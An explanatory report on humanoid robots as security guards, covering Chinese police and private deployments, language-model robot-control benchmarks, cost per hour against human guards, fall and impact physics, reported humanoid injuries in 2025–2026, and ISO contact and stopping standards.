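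The largest of these police deployments uses robots with a human-like upper body and four wheels. Hangzhou put 15 of them on duty on 1 May 2026, mostly around the West Lake tourist area. Each is 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms. Their maker, SUPCON, told Reuters that they work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control. The company said they move between preset positions at intersections while police monitor them from a central platform. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, said nearly 50 were operating in about eight cities by August.

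Early use was much lighter than those hours suggest. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) put the squad's total service at 647.7 hours by late June, which works out at about 46 minutes per robot per day. Use then seems to have increased, as the robots had issued more than 25,000 warnings by June and more than 170,000 by August. If they issued warnings at a constant hourly rate, they had worked about 4,400 hours by August, or two and a half hours a day each.

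SUPCON also credits the robots with helping to cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40 percent. That is the most encouraging figure on deterrence from any of these deployments, but Reuters could not verify it, and the traffic police did not respond. A cyclist who forgets a helmet is also much easier to influence than a burglar. If a rider ignores three reminders, the robot sends a record to a police centre. A human there decides what happens next, Popa (2026) reported in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

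Private security firms divide the work the same way. On 31 July 2026 the Xiamen company 国投智能 and its partners put 100 security robots into service, including four-wheeled outdoor patrol robots, indoor reception robots and humanoids that patrol and carry goods. 林露虹 (2026) explained in *“厦门造”保安机器人将赴全国多地上岗* that the robots patrol and send anything unusual to a control platform, and that human guards then assess it and act. The partners aim to have 10,000 robots at work within three years and to give robots about a third of basic patrol work within five years. China has 6.76 million guards, so 10,000 robots would be one for every 676 guards.

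In *百台厦门造保安机器人集结入列*, 陈磊 (2026) quoted the chairman of 国投智能 describing the robots' work as night patrols, duty in bad weather and continuous inspection, which would free guards to handle emergencies. Nobody involved proposed having the robots restrain people.

Four-legged robots already patrol industrial parks, hospitals and schools in Guangdong, and can set off lights and sirens when they detect something unusual. 扶贝贝 and 杭莹 (2026), in *机器人集中“上岗”广东公共服务*, wrote that they can also work with devices that catch a target in a net from a distance. A robot dog can climb stairs and doesn't have to balance on two feet, so a humanoid's main advantage is having hands.

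On 9 October 2026 UBTECH, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, signed an agreement with C&D, a supply-chain and property company in Xiamen, to form a joint venture and sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030. Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026) listed logistics and warehousing, security inspection and services in urban public spaces among the intended uses. UBTECH's Chinese statement, carried by 财经网's *优必选与建发股份战略合作，推动人形机器人在房地产开发等领域的应用* (2026), uses the term 安防巡检, which means making security rounds and checking for problems. It doesn't mention protecting people from attackers. The sales target covers all uses, and the companies did not announce how many of the robots would do security work.

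### What robots can do without a human operator

Most of these robots move by themselves along routes that people have prepared. An autonomous guard would also have to cope with a blocked corridor, a strange noise or a visitor with an unusual request. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have recently made robots better at handling unfamiliar instructions. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) measured this progress.

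In the November 2026 test, each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks were household and light industrial, such as carrying a box to a shelf and playing a melody on a toy piano. A model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts at it, each with different lighting, layout and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

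Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing a package on the way. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine. This suggests that a robot guard could walk a patrol but not search a bag full of clothes. However, none of the ten tasks was a guard's task, and nobody in the simulation tried to stop the robot.

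Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. A robot guard would therefore probably need a trained controller to keep it upright and a language model to choose where it goes.

Robots have improved very quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combined results from several robot benchmarks and estimated that relative capability had grown more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. On five benchmarks tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in the same three months. But robots were still slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

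These results make Wang Xingxing's forecast more believable than it would have been a year earlier. He predicted a breakthrough within one to three years, or between late 2027 and late 2029. He had an incentive to be optimistic because he sells robots and had just taken his company public, but the benchmark gains come from outside Unitree.

Even after a breakthrough in understanding tasks, robots might not be reliable enough. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten can be useful because the reader can check its answers, but nobody is there to check a robot's work on a night patrol. If a round consists of 30 steps, such as opening a door or reading a gauge, and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will complete only 74 percent of rounds correctly (0.99 to the power of 30). At 80 percent per step, the level Playground uses, it would almost never finish a round without a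 mistake.

### Covering a post around the clock

Unitree promises that the H2-X's battery will last eight hours while the robot is standing, compared with three hours for the standard H2, according to Global Times. Free Press Journal noted that Unitree had not confirmed how long the new robot's battery lasts under load. If the H2's three hours include walking, the two figures are not comparable and the improvement is smaller than it looks.

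Assuming a recharge takes two hours, two robots can guard a single gate at all hours whether their batteries last eight hours or three, because each recharges faster than the other runs down. With eight-hour batteries, robot A works from midnight until 8 a.m. Robot B takes over until 4 p.m., while A recharges for two hours and waits for six. A then works until midnight. With three-hour batteries, B relieves A at 3 a.m., and A finishes recharging by 5 a.m., an hour before its next turn.

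A shorter battery life does mean more handovers. The eight-hour robots swap 3 times a day and the three-hour robots swap 8 times, or about 1,100 and 2,900 times a year. At each swap, one robot walks to the charger while the other walks to the gate. If one swap in a thousand went wrong, the gate would be left unguarded about once a year with the longer battery and three times with the shorter one.

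Longer running time reduces the number of robots needed only when many posts share a fleet. A robot that runs for three hours and charges for two is available 60 percent of the time, so 12 posts need at least 20 robots. If it runs for eight hours between charges, it is available 80 percent of the time, and 12 posts need at least 15. A single post needs two robots in either case. It would need a third if constant patrolling drained the battery in less than two hours, because the second robot would run down before the first had recharged.

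猛犸新闻's *江苏多地物业引进机器人保安 每月仅耗电200度* (2026) reported on 31 October that property managers in Jiangsu province had brought in patrol robots that each did the work of five guards. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time guard works about 2,000 of them, so staffing one post continuously takes 4.4 guards, or about five with holidays and sickness. The claim may therefore mean only that a robot can stay on duty around the clock. Internet users asked whether the robots could climb stairs, arrive quickly when a lift broke down or put out a small fire, which people expect of the guards they would replace.

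### The cost per hour compared with a guard

EngineAI promotes its T800 as stronger than most adult workers, with more endurance, at about a third of the cost, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'* (2025). A rough calculation for one post staffed around the clock shows the conditions under which a robot like the H2-X would save money.

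Industry totals give a rough estimate of what a Chinese guard costs. 林露虹 counted 6.76 million guards, and the market they work in is worth just over 360 billion yuan a year, or about 53,000 yuan per guard. Customers pay this amount, so it includes the security firm's overheads and profit and is probably higher than the guard's wage. Spread over 2,000 hours, it comes to 26.6 yuan an hour.

The price of the H2-X is unknown, so this estimate uses the H2's list price of $29,900. At the exchange rate Shenzhen Government Online used, 5,000 yuan to $720, an H2 costs about 208,000 yuan and the two robots for the post cost about 416,000. If they last three years, the purchase costs 15.8 yuan for each hour of cover. Repairs, assumed to cost 15 percent of the price each year, add 7.1 yuan. Electricity adds about 0.2 yuan, based on the Jiangsu robots' use of 200 kilowatt-hours a month and an assumed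 price of 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The total is 23.1 yuan an hour, excluding the cost of supervising the robots.

If the supervisor costs as much per hour as a guard, the total depends on how many posts that person can watch:

| Posts per supervisor | Supervision, yuan per hour | Total, yuan per hour | Compared with a guard at 26.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6 | 49.7 | 87 percent more |
| 5 | 5.3 | 28.4 | 7 percent more |
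| 10 | 2.7 | 25.8 | 3 percent less |

The robots become cheaper once one person can watch eight posts. To reach that point, they have to cut the human hours at the gate by about 87 percent, counting any time a guard spends walking over to deal with something a robot found.

Other assumptions could also reverse such a narrow result. Robots that lasted only two years would cost 31 yuan an hour even without supervision, while robots that lasted five would pay off with one supervisor for every three posts. If guards work 2,600 hours a year for the same pay, they cost 20.5 yuan an hour, less than robots that last three years. Supervision matters most, because if every robot needs its own operator or escort, even a free robot costs more than a guard. The New York trial failed for this reason, and a teleoperated H2-X would too.

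The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the AI. Playground projects that, if recent progress continues, within a year the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, at about $12 per task. That is about 83 yuan, or the cost of three hours of a Chinese guard's time. Computing costs may fall quickly, but at that price a robot's owner could afford to use such a system only for rare problems.

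The case for robots is much stronger where guards earn more. American guards average about $40,000 a year, or $19 an hour. At the H2's list price and with the same assumptions about lifespan and repairs, the two robots would cost about $3.30 an hour, so they would pay for themselves by replacing only about 17 percent of the human hours. Adding one supervisor for every ten posts would bring the total to about $5.20 an hour, which is close to EngineAI's one third. But American buyers may not be able to buy the robot, because 404 Media reports that the Federal Communications Commission has banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots. The San Antonio airport had also turned down a cheaper machine because it did the work badly.

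Leasing can move some of the risk to the supplier. The Xiamen partners rent out their robots and charge according to results, so a robot that breaks early or needs constant help costs both the partners and the customer money.

For now, humanoids earn far more as entertainers than they would as guards. One Shenzhen business with six humanoids and six robot dogs, from makers including Unitree and EngineAI, charges 3,000 to 5,000 yuan per show. A guard earns about 4,400 yuan a month, so an owner who can book enough shows has little reason to use the robot as a guard.

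## How a humanoid can injure the people around it

Nobody was hurt when the H2-X's leg broke in Hangzhou, because the robot fell on a mat with no one beside it. A security guard, however, works among people. Even a rescue that goes as planned can hurt the person being rescued, and critics found an example in the launch video.

### The dive at the child dummy

In one scene, the H2-X dives to knock a child-sized dummy out of the path of a slow-moving car, and the dummy flies onto the pavement. Landymore wrote that for a real child this would be "a one way ticket to brain damage".

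The best reply is that a rescuer sometimes has to cause a lesser injury to prevent a greater one. Few people would blame a passer-by who broke a child's arm while shoving the child clear of a lorry. Whether this excuses the robot depends mostly on how fast the car was going.

Suppose a 20-kilogram child moves off together with whatever hits it. A 1,400-kilogram car travelling at 10 kilometres an hour (2.8 metres per second) would throw the child at about 2.7 metres per second. A 70-kilogram robot diving at 3 metres per second would throw the child at 70 × 3 ÷ 90, or about 2.3 metres per second. Unitree hasn't published either speed, but on these assumptions the robot would hit the child almost as hard as the car.

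The dive could still be worthwhile because it keeps the child away from the wheels. But at that speed, a driver who reacts within a second can stop in just over three metres, so a loud warning might have been enough. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would throw the child at 13.7 metres per second, with about 35 times the energy of the robot's push. The dive would then be much easier to defend, if the robot could get there in time.

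Engineers could settle the argument by driving the car at a crash-test dummy with accelerometers in its head, once without the robot and once with it, and comparing the injuries. The usual measure of head injury is the Head Injury Criterion, T × a^2.5, where a is the head's average acceleration in multiples of gravity over a period of T seconds, and the period is chosen to give the highest result. American car safety rules allow a maximum of 700 for a dummy the size of a six-year-old. The engineers would also need to record chest injuries and whether a wheel ran over the dummy.

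They would have to count unnecessary dives too. Say a dive does harm D, the car would do harm C, and the chance of the car hitting the child is p. A dive that always works then reduces the expected harm only when p × C is greater than D. If a dive does half as much harm as the car, more than half of the robot's dives have to be at children the car would have hit for diving to reduce harm overall.

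### Falling

A humanoid can fall on someone even if its software has no faults. A push or a wet floor may be enough to topple it. Switching the robot off doesn't help, because cutting power to a walking biped causes an uncontrolled fall (*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

A simple model of a fall treats the robot as a uniform rod of mass m = 70 kilograms and length L = 1.8 metres, toppling about its feet. Its centre of mass starts at a height of L/2, so the fall releases mgL/2, or about 620 joules. All of this energy goes into rotation, and a rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3. Setting ½(mL²/3)ω² equal to mgL/2 gives ω² = 3g/L, where ω is the robot's rate of turning when it lands. The head moves at ωL, so it hits the ground at √(3gL), or about 7.3 metres per second (26 kilometres an hour). An object dropped from 2.7 metres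 lands at the same speed.

A falling robot hits someone standing nearby earlier in the fall, when it is moving more slowly. At a height h above the ground, the robot's head is moving at √(3g(L − h)). The table shows how fast it would hit a person's head.

| Person | Height of their head | Speed of the robot's head |
|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 1.7 m/s |
| Standing child | 1.1 m | 4.5 m/s |
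| Crouching adult | 0.8 m | 5.4 m/s |
| Person on the ground | 0.2 m | 6.9 m/s |

A falling humanoid is therefore most dangerous to children and to people who are already down, and a guard is likely to meet people who are down in an emergency. European bicycle helmet tests drop a helmeted dummy head onto flat steel at about 5.4 metres per second. The crouching adult would be hit at the same speed without a helmet.

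How severe the injury is depends heavily on how much the colliding surfaces give. In this model, the robot's head hits with an effective mass of m/3, or about 23 kilograms. If it hits a 4.5-kilogram human head that is free to move, and the two surfaces give by a total of 1 centimetre, the crouching adult's Head Injury Criterion is about 650. With half a centimetre of give it rises to about 1,800, and with 3 centimetres of soft padding it drops to about 125.

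The same formula applies to the child in the video. A child 1.1 metres tall who toppled stiffly would hit the pavement head first at 5.7 metres per second. If the head stopped within 1 centimetre, the criterion would be about 1,200, above the limit of 700. Landymore's objection is therefore reasonable, although "one way ticket" is too strong. Children often fall without lasting harm because they bend their knees and put out their hands, but a child thrown by a heavy robot has less chance to do either.

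The rod model is simplified and assumes that the robot's feet stay in place and its weight is evenly distributed. A real robot's knees may buckle and its motors may slow the fall, which would soften the impact. A running start, a push or a hard metal corner would make it worse. In the model, a rod that starts at rest, leaning by 5 degrees, takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the ground, which leaves little time to escape.

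*SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller that turns a falling robot so that its lower body lands first and its arms absorb some of the energy. Over more than 5,000 falls, it cut the peak contact force with the ground by 68 percent. Landing on the lower body first would probably help a bystander too, but an arm stretched out to break the fall could hit someone. The controller was designed to protect the robot's own head and hands, and the researchers measured forces on the robot.

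Padding would be more useful to bystanders. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) used a 42-kilogram EngineAI PM01 and tested materials by dropping a 5-kilogram weight on them from one metre, an impact of 49 joules. In the rod model, a toppling PM01 releases about 280 joules and an H2 about 620, though a real fall spreads this energy over several points of contact. A buyer would need tests of the whole robot falling on a dummy, because a material that passes the smaller test may be too thin for the larger impact.

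### Striking, crushing and detached parts

A robot's arm or leg can hit a person during a planned movement, an attempt to regain balance or a malfunction. A larger robot can hit much harder. An H2 weighs about twice as much as a G1 and is about 1.4 times as tall. If both turned their hips at the same rate, the H2's foot would move 1.4 times as fast and its kick would carry nearly four times the energy. The fact that people have walked away from a G1's kick is therefore poor evidence that an H2-X's kick would be safe.

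A former engineer at the American company Figure AI alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that the company's humanoids were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. The engineer also said that a malfunctioning robot had narrowly missed an employee and left a deep gash in a refrigerator's steel door, according to Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*. These are one side's allegations in a legal dispute, but they describe a danger that can exist even when few injuries have been recorded.

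A humanoid can crush someone without moving fast. At the H2's maximum arm torque of 120 newton-metres, a closing elbow would squeeze a finger caught 5 centimetres from its axis with 2,400 newtons, the weight of about 245 kilograms. A robot can also press someone against a wall, or fall on a child and lie there until someone lifts it off.

Many collisions combine a brief impact with sustained pressure. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the impact usually comes first, and that human tissue tolerates more force during the impact than during the pressure that follows. Contact limits for robots therefore treat the two phases separately. If a robot stops with its arm against someone's throat, the pressure continues after the impact ends.

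Parts can also come off. Smithsonian Magazine reported that at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, one robot's head fell off during the 1,500 metres and another lost an arm in a fall. During preparations for the following year's games, robots crashed into barriers and broke at the waist, according to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). A 4-kilogram lower leg that came off mid-kick at 5 metres per second would carry about 50 joules, roughly the same as the weight in the padding test. The broken end might also have sharp edges or live wires.

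### Reported injuries in 2025 and 2026

At least seven people have reportedly been hurt by humanoids at shows, rehearsals and informal demonstrations since November 2025.

| Date and place | What happened | Control | Reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang, China | Turning kick hit a five-year-old girl in the face | Operator | Four milk teeth lost, three stitches |
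| December 2025, an office, apparently in China | G1 copied a man's kick and hit him in the groin | The man's own motion-capture suit | Pain |
| February 2026, shopping centre in Chengdu | Robot left its path and knocked over an elderly spectator | Preset path | Bruising |
| February 2026, a show in China | Fallen G1 thrashed and hit a man who had tried to catch it | Unclear | Bleeding nose |
| March 2026, shopping centre in Linyi | Robot's leg hit a boy who had crossed the cordon | Pre-programmed routine | Unspecified |
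| March 2026, shopping centre in Shaanxi province | Robot's arm hit a child in the face during a dance | Unclear | Unspecified |
| 1 June 2026, amusement park in Urumqi | Spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen | Operator, according to his parents | Pain, no serious injury |

The best-documented case is also the most serious. The Xiangyang girl was visiting the museum with her kindergarten. In *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), by the Nanjing news outlet 紫牛新闻, her mother, who repeatedly watched the museum's security footage, said that the robot took two steps forward under an operator's control, raised its leg and turned while her daughter stood still. The kick knocked out one front tooth and loosened another, and the girl later lost three more teeth. By August 2026 she had had five laser treatments for the scar, and doctors could not yet tell whether her adult teeth would grow normally.

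The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It also said the robot was still being rehearsed and was not part of a scheduled public show, but the mother said the kindergarten had come specifically to watch it perform. She also said there was no barrier or warning line, and that nobody had given the family the operator's training records or the robot's logs. The company that ran the exhibits confirmed to the magazine China Newsweek that Unitree made the robot (中国新闻周刊, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The company and the family settled in August, and the museum has continued its robot shows, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, 2026).

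The Urumqi kick spread much further online, although there is less evidence about what happened. Futurism noted that internet users joked about a robot uprising. Landymore's article on the H2-X says the robot kicked the boy in the chest, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* and most other accounts say it kicked him in the abdomen. The database describes the robot only as "likely" a G1 and says nobody has established why it kicked him. According to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), the parents complained that staff had been steering the robot and offered no help afterwards. They went to the police, and the attraction drew criticism for not apologising, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

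The man with the bleeding nose, apparently the robot's operator, had tried to grab the G1 as it lost its balance. Eren Chen, who posted the video, blamed a controller trained to do whatever it takes to stand up. He also mentioned a possible fracture, which nobody has confirmed. Chen says he works for a competitor, Booster Robotics, but his explanation is plausible because Lei and colleagues also warned that robots that get up aggressively can endanger people nearby. Landymore added that other G1s often thrash their limbs after falling.

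Delay caused the accident in the office. The G1 was copying the man about a second late, Futurism reported, and in that time it had moved in front of him. A remote operator could make the same mistake with a robot guard, because the robot and a bystander can move closer together before a command takes effect.

In Linyi, staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly warned people to stay back, but a curious boy crossed it. The rental company said that a robot could not stop a routine in time once it had received the command, according to 胡淑娟's Yicai article *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026). The Shaanxi robot likewise failed to detect the child and kept dancing, according to another automatically generated summary, the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

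Nothing in these accounts suggests that a robot chose to attack anyone. Five of the seven injuries came from kicks or dance moves, which a robot that only patrols doesn't need. The other two happened when a robot walked into someone and when a fallen robot thrashed about, and either could happen in almost any job. A buyer could therefore avoid much of the risk by choosing a robot that isn't programmed to do martial arts, but Unitree promotes the H2-X for those skills.

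### The viral videos of Unitree's H1

Three widely shared videos from 2025 show the H1, an older Unitree humanoid that is about as tall as the H2 but much lighter, at 47 kilograms. None shows a confirmed injury.

In the first, an H1 lurches towards spectators behind a barrier at a festival, and security guards pull it back. Captions described an attack or a headbutt. Black Dot Research's *Does this video show an AI humanoid robot attacking* (2025) cites clearer footage in which the robot touches nobody. It suggests that the robot may have tripped on a ledge at the foot of the barrier, and rates the claim of an attack "unproven". It places the scene at a lantern festival in Taishan on 15 February and reports finding no official explanation. The Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) places it in Tianjin on 9 February and reports that the organisers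 called it a "simple robot failure" and promised extra safety measures. The fact-check is more convincing on the location because it matches the guards' uniforms to other footage of the Taishan festival.

The second video shows an H1 flailing while tied to a stand by its head, close to two people working on it. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reported a YouTube channel's theory that the tether made the robot react as if it were falling. The article also suggested that a program might have run incorrectly. Unitree had not replied to New Atlas' questions.

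The third case, from July, has a more reliable explanation. An H1 hanging from a crane at REK, a robot combat company, thrashed until the crane fell, narrowly missing technicians (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). Dynamic Business reported that Cix Liv of REK said his team had run a full-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground. A balancing controller relies on the floor pushing back when a leg pushes down. Without a floor, each correction fails and the next can be more violent. The same could happen to a guard robot if several people lifted it off its feet.

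### Why there are no reliable injury rates

Three of the seven cases involve a confirmed or likely G1, and Unitree has built 10,000 to 20,000 G1s, which gives 1.5 to 3 injuries for every 10,000 robots. This rate is a poor measure of safety because many of those robots are in laboratories or may never have been near a crowd, and an injury that nobody filmed may never reach the news. A rate per hour spent near people would be far more useful.

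People's exposure to robots is also growing quickly. The research firm iiMedia put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026. With up to ten times as many shows, more injuries would be likely even if each show were no more dangerous.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types of accident. Falls onto a person were the largest type, with 18 events, but blows from arms, torsos and legs together accounted for 25. Another 12 involved crushing or pinching while a robot and a person passed an object between them. These figures help show what to test for, but they don't give an accident rate without counts of robots or working hours. The types also mix causes with results, since a "perception error" can end in a blow from an arm.

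Insurers normally get better figures from claims, but a lawyer told Yicai that commercial robots in China had almost no claims history, and that new models with different hardware and software arrive so often that old data may not apply to them.

### How guard work increases the danger

Organisers can put a show behind a barrier and clear the area before a robot kicks. One Chinese amusement park manager told China Newsweek that he has an operator and a separate safety attendant at every show, and bans large, fast movements when robots interact with children. A robot guard, however, has to work among the public, and buyers want robot guards partly to employ fewer people.

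Crowds also make it harder for a robot to avoid people. Zhou Di (周迪), an engineer quoted by Yicai, said that children dart about, people block the robot's sensors, and robots can't be relied on to avoid moving obstacles. A falling H2 half a metre wide would cover about 0.9 square metres, so in a crowd with two people per square metre it would land on about two of them. They might not be able to step aside, and in a panic others could trip over the fallen robot.

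People are also likely to grab a guard robot. An intruder may try to push it over, a frightened person may hold on to its arm, and a colleague may try to catch it, as the man with the bleeding nose did. Each of these actions puts an unexpected load on the robot and brings a face or hand close to its joints. Zhou said that many operators leave joint torque and range of movement at high settings to make shows more impressive. An owner who wanted a guard robot to stop attackers would also have a reason to leave them high.

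A robot protecting someone from a knife attack poses all these dangers at once. The attacker is within arm's reach of the victim, so the robot has to work within arm's reach of both. Unitree recommends keeping two to three metres away, which would keep onlookers clear of a 1.8-metre robot if it toppled, but an attacker could shove it backwards onto the victim.

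## Safety standards and the problem of stopping a balancing robot

Factories have protected workers from heavy robots for decades, so their methods are the natural starting point for robot guard rules. Most of these methods come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards are voluntary but often serve as evidence that a machine is safe. The standards work by keeping people away from the robot or by making any contact slow and gentle, which is hardly possible when a robot steps between a victim and an attacker.

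### Fences, distance and speed

The simplest protection is a fence with a switch on the gate that stops the robot when someone goes in. Without a fence, the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it, so engineers work out how far the person and the robot will travel in the meantime. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots, makes the formulas for this binding, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The result is called the protective separation distance, S:

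S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at v_r. The robot takes time T_r to react and a further T_s to stop, covering a distance S_s while it stops. C allows for a hand reaching in before the sensors detect it, and Z for errors in the measured positions.

For a small arm fixed to a bench and moving at 0.3 metres per second, the separation distance S is only about 35 centimetres. This assumes a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds and a person approaching at 0.8 metres per second, the values used in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026).

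A walking humanoid needs far more room. Suppose it walks at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.8 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop. ISO's fixed value for a person's walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. With 0.2 metres for C and Z together, S is 1.6 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 2.14 metres. Unitree's advice to stay two to three metres away is about right for such a robot if people approach at walking speed. If an attacker runs at 4 metres per second, the distance grows to 4.3 metres.

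The distance also changes as a robot ages. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker braking, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and less certain sensing raise it from 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and the weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A humanoid's stopping time varies even when the robot is new. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that it depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride, so engineers have to use the longest time they have measured.

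A guard has to come closer than this distance to check a pass, and much closer to shield someone. Slowing the robot shortens the distance, but the "reduced speed" in ISO 10218-2 is at most 250 millimetres per second, a sixth of brisk walking speed. At that speed a robot could still check passes, but it would take 20 seconds to reach a victim five metres away.

### Limits on the force of contact

The remaining method lets the robot touch people but limits how hard. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), gives the contact limits that ISO adopted in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066.

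| Part of the body | Sustained force | Brief impact | Peak sustained pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |

The robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A padded forearm could exceed the force limit while staying within the pressure limit, and a sharp edge could do the reverse. Both limits double for brief impacts on most of the body, but not on the head or face.

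The pressure limits come from tests on 100 adults, who reported when pressure began to hurt. Each limit is the third quartile of their answers, so about three quarters of them would have felt some pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of minor injuries, such as the swelling or small bruises described in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. None of this work was about children, whom a robot guard in a shopping centre would meet all day.

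*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* found that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 kept the limits unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues note that the annex is guidance, but the standard's binding text refers to it. The binding text also requires force and pressure measurements, and a separate risk assessment for any contact with the head or face.

To apply a force limit, engineers turn it into a speed. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh. The force peaks when the spring is fully compressed. At that moment the spring holds the energy ½μv², where v is the speed of the collision and μ is m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H). A spring compressed by a force F holds F²/2k, so the highest permitted speed is:

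v = F ÷ √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the face 4.4 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre. A rigid 70-kilogram robot could therefore hit someone's chest at no more than 0.35 metres per second, and their face at no more than 0.12. If the person had their back to a wall and could not recoil, the chest limit would drop to about 0.21 metres per second.

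Making the robot lighter barely raises the permitted speed for contact with the face. At 35 kilograms the limit is still 0.12 metres per second, because the head is so much lighter than either robot. Padding helps more, since a layer as soft as the face would halve the combined stiffness and raise the limit by about 40 percent, though only to 0.16 metres per second.

### Restraint and shielding within the limits

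A robot held to these limits could press on an attacker's chest with a steady force of no more than 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. To stop an 80-kilogram man running at 4 metres per second, it would need to apply an average of 1,280 newtons over half a metre, more than four times the limit for a brief impact.

DGUV's other conditions rule out restraint even more plainly. A trapped person must always have a way to get free, and the robot must not knock anyone over. If trapping can't be avoided altogether, the robot should trap only arms or hands. It must never touch the eyes or larynx. Restraint means trapping someone on purpose, and a person who fights back may twist until the robot's arm is against their neck or face.

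The limits protect workers from accidents with machines that aren't meant to use force on people. A human guard who pins a man to the floor also presses harder than 140 newtons, so exceeding the limits doesn't prove that restraint is wrong. But a manufacturer that doesn't follow them needs other limits to design to, and ISO has published none for holding a person who resists.

Supporters of robot guards can reply that the robot doesn't need to restrain or push anyone. It could stand in the way, sound an alarm, light up the scene and record it. If a man runs into a robot that is standing still, he caused the collision. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* uses the same example to show that even a stationary robot behaving correctly can't guarantee safety.

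A robot standing half a metre from the victim, while the attacker circles at a metre and a half, has to move only a third as fast as the attacker to stay between them. If the attacker walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot must move at about 0.53 metres per second. This advantage shrinks as the attacker gets closer, and under the rigid-robot estimate, even a sidestep at 0.53 metres per second is too fast for contact with the victim's chest.

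Balance is a bigger problem than speed. A steady push of about 63 newtons at a height of 1.3 metres tips over a 70-kilogram robot standing upright with its heels 12 centimetres behind its centre of mass. With one foot braced half a metre back, the robot could resist about 260 newtons, but an angry adult can briefly shove harder than that. The robot would then have to step back or fall towards the person it is shielding, who is right behind it.

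Shielding within the limits could therefore plausibly work against someone who hesitates, but would offer little protection otherwise. The alarm and the recording are useful either way, but they don't require a humanoid.

### Why a balancing robot can't simply switch off

A factory arm bolted to the floor is safest without power. The emergency stop cuts the power, brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays in place. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine stops under control before the power goes off, and in a category 2 stop, the power stays on after the machine stops.

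Each of these stop categories causes trouble for a two-legged robot. A Category 0 stop makes the robot fall. Brakes on every joint would not prevent this, because a robot frozen in mid-stride has its weight beyond its feet. A Category 1 stop works only if the robot ends up kneeling, sitting or lying down before the power goes off. A Category 2 stop leaves a strong machine powered next to whoever pressed the button, controlled by balancing software that may itself be at fault.

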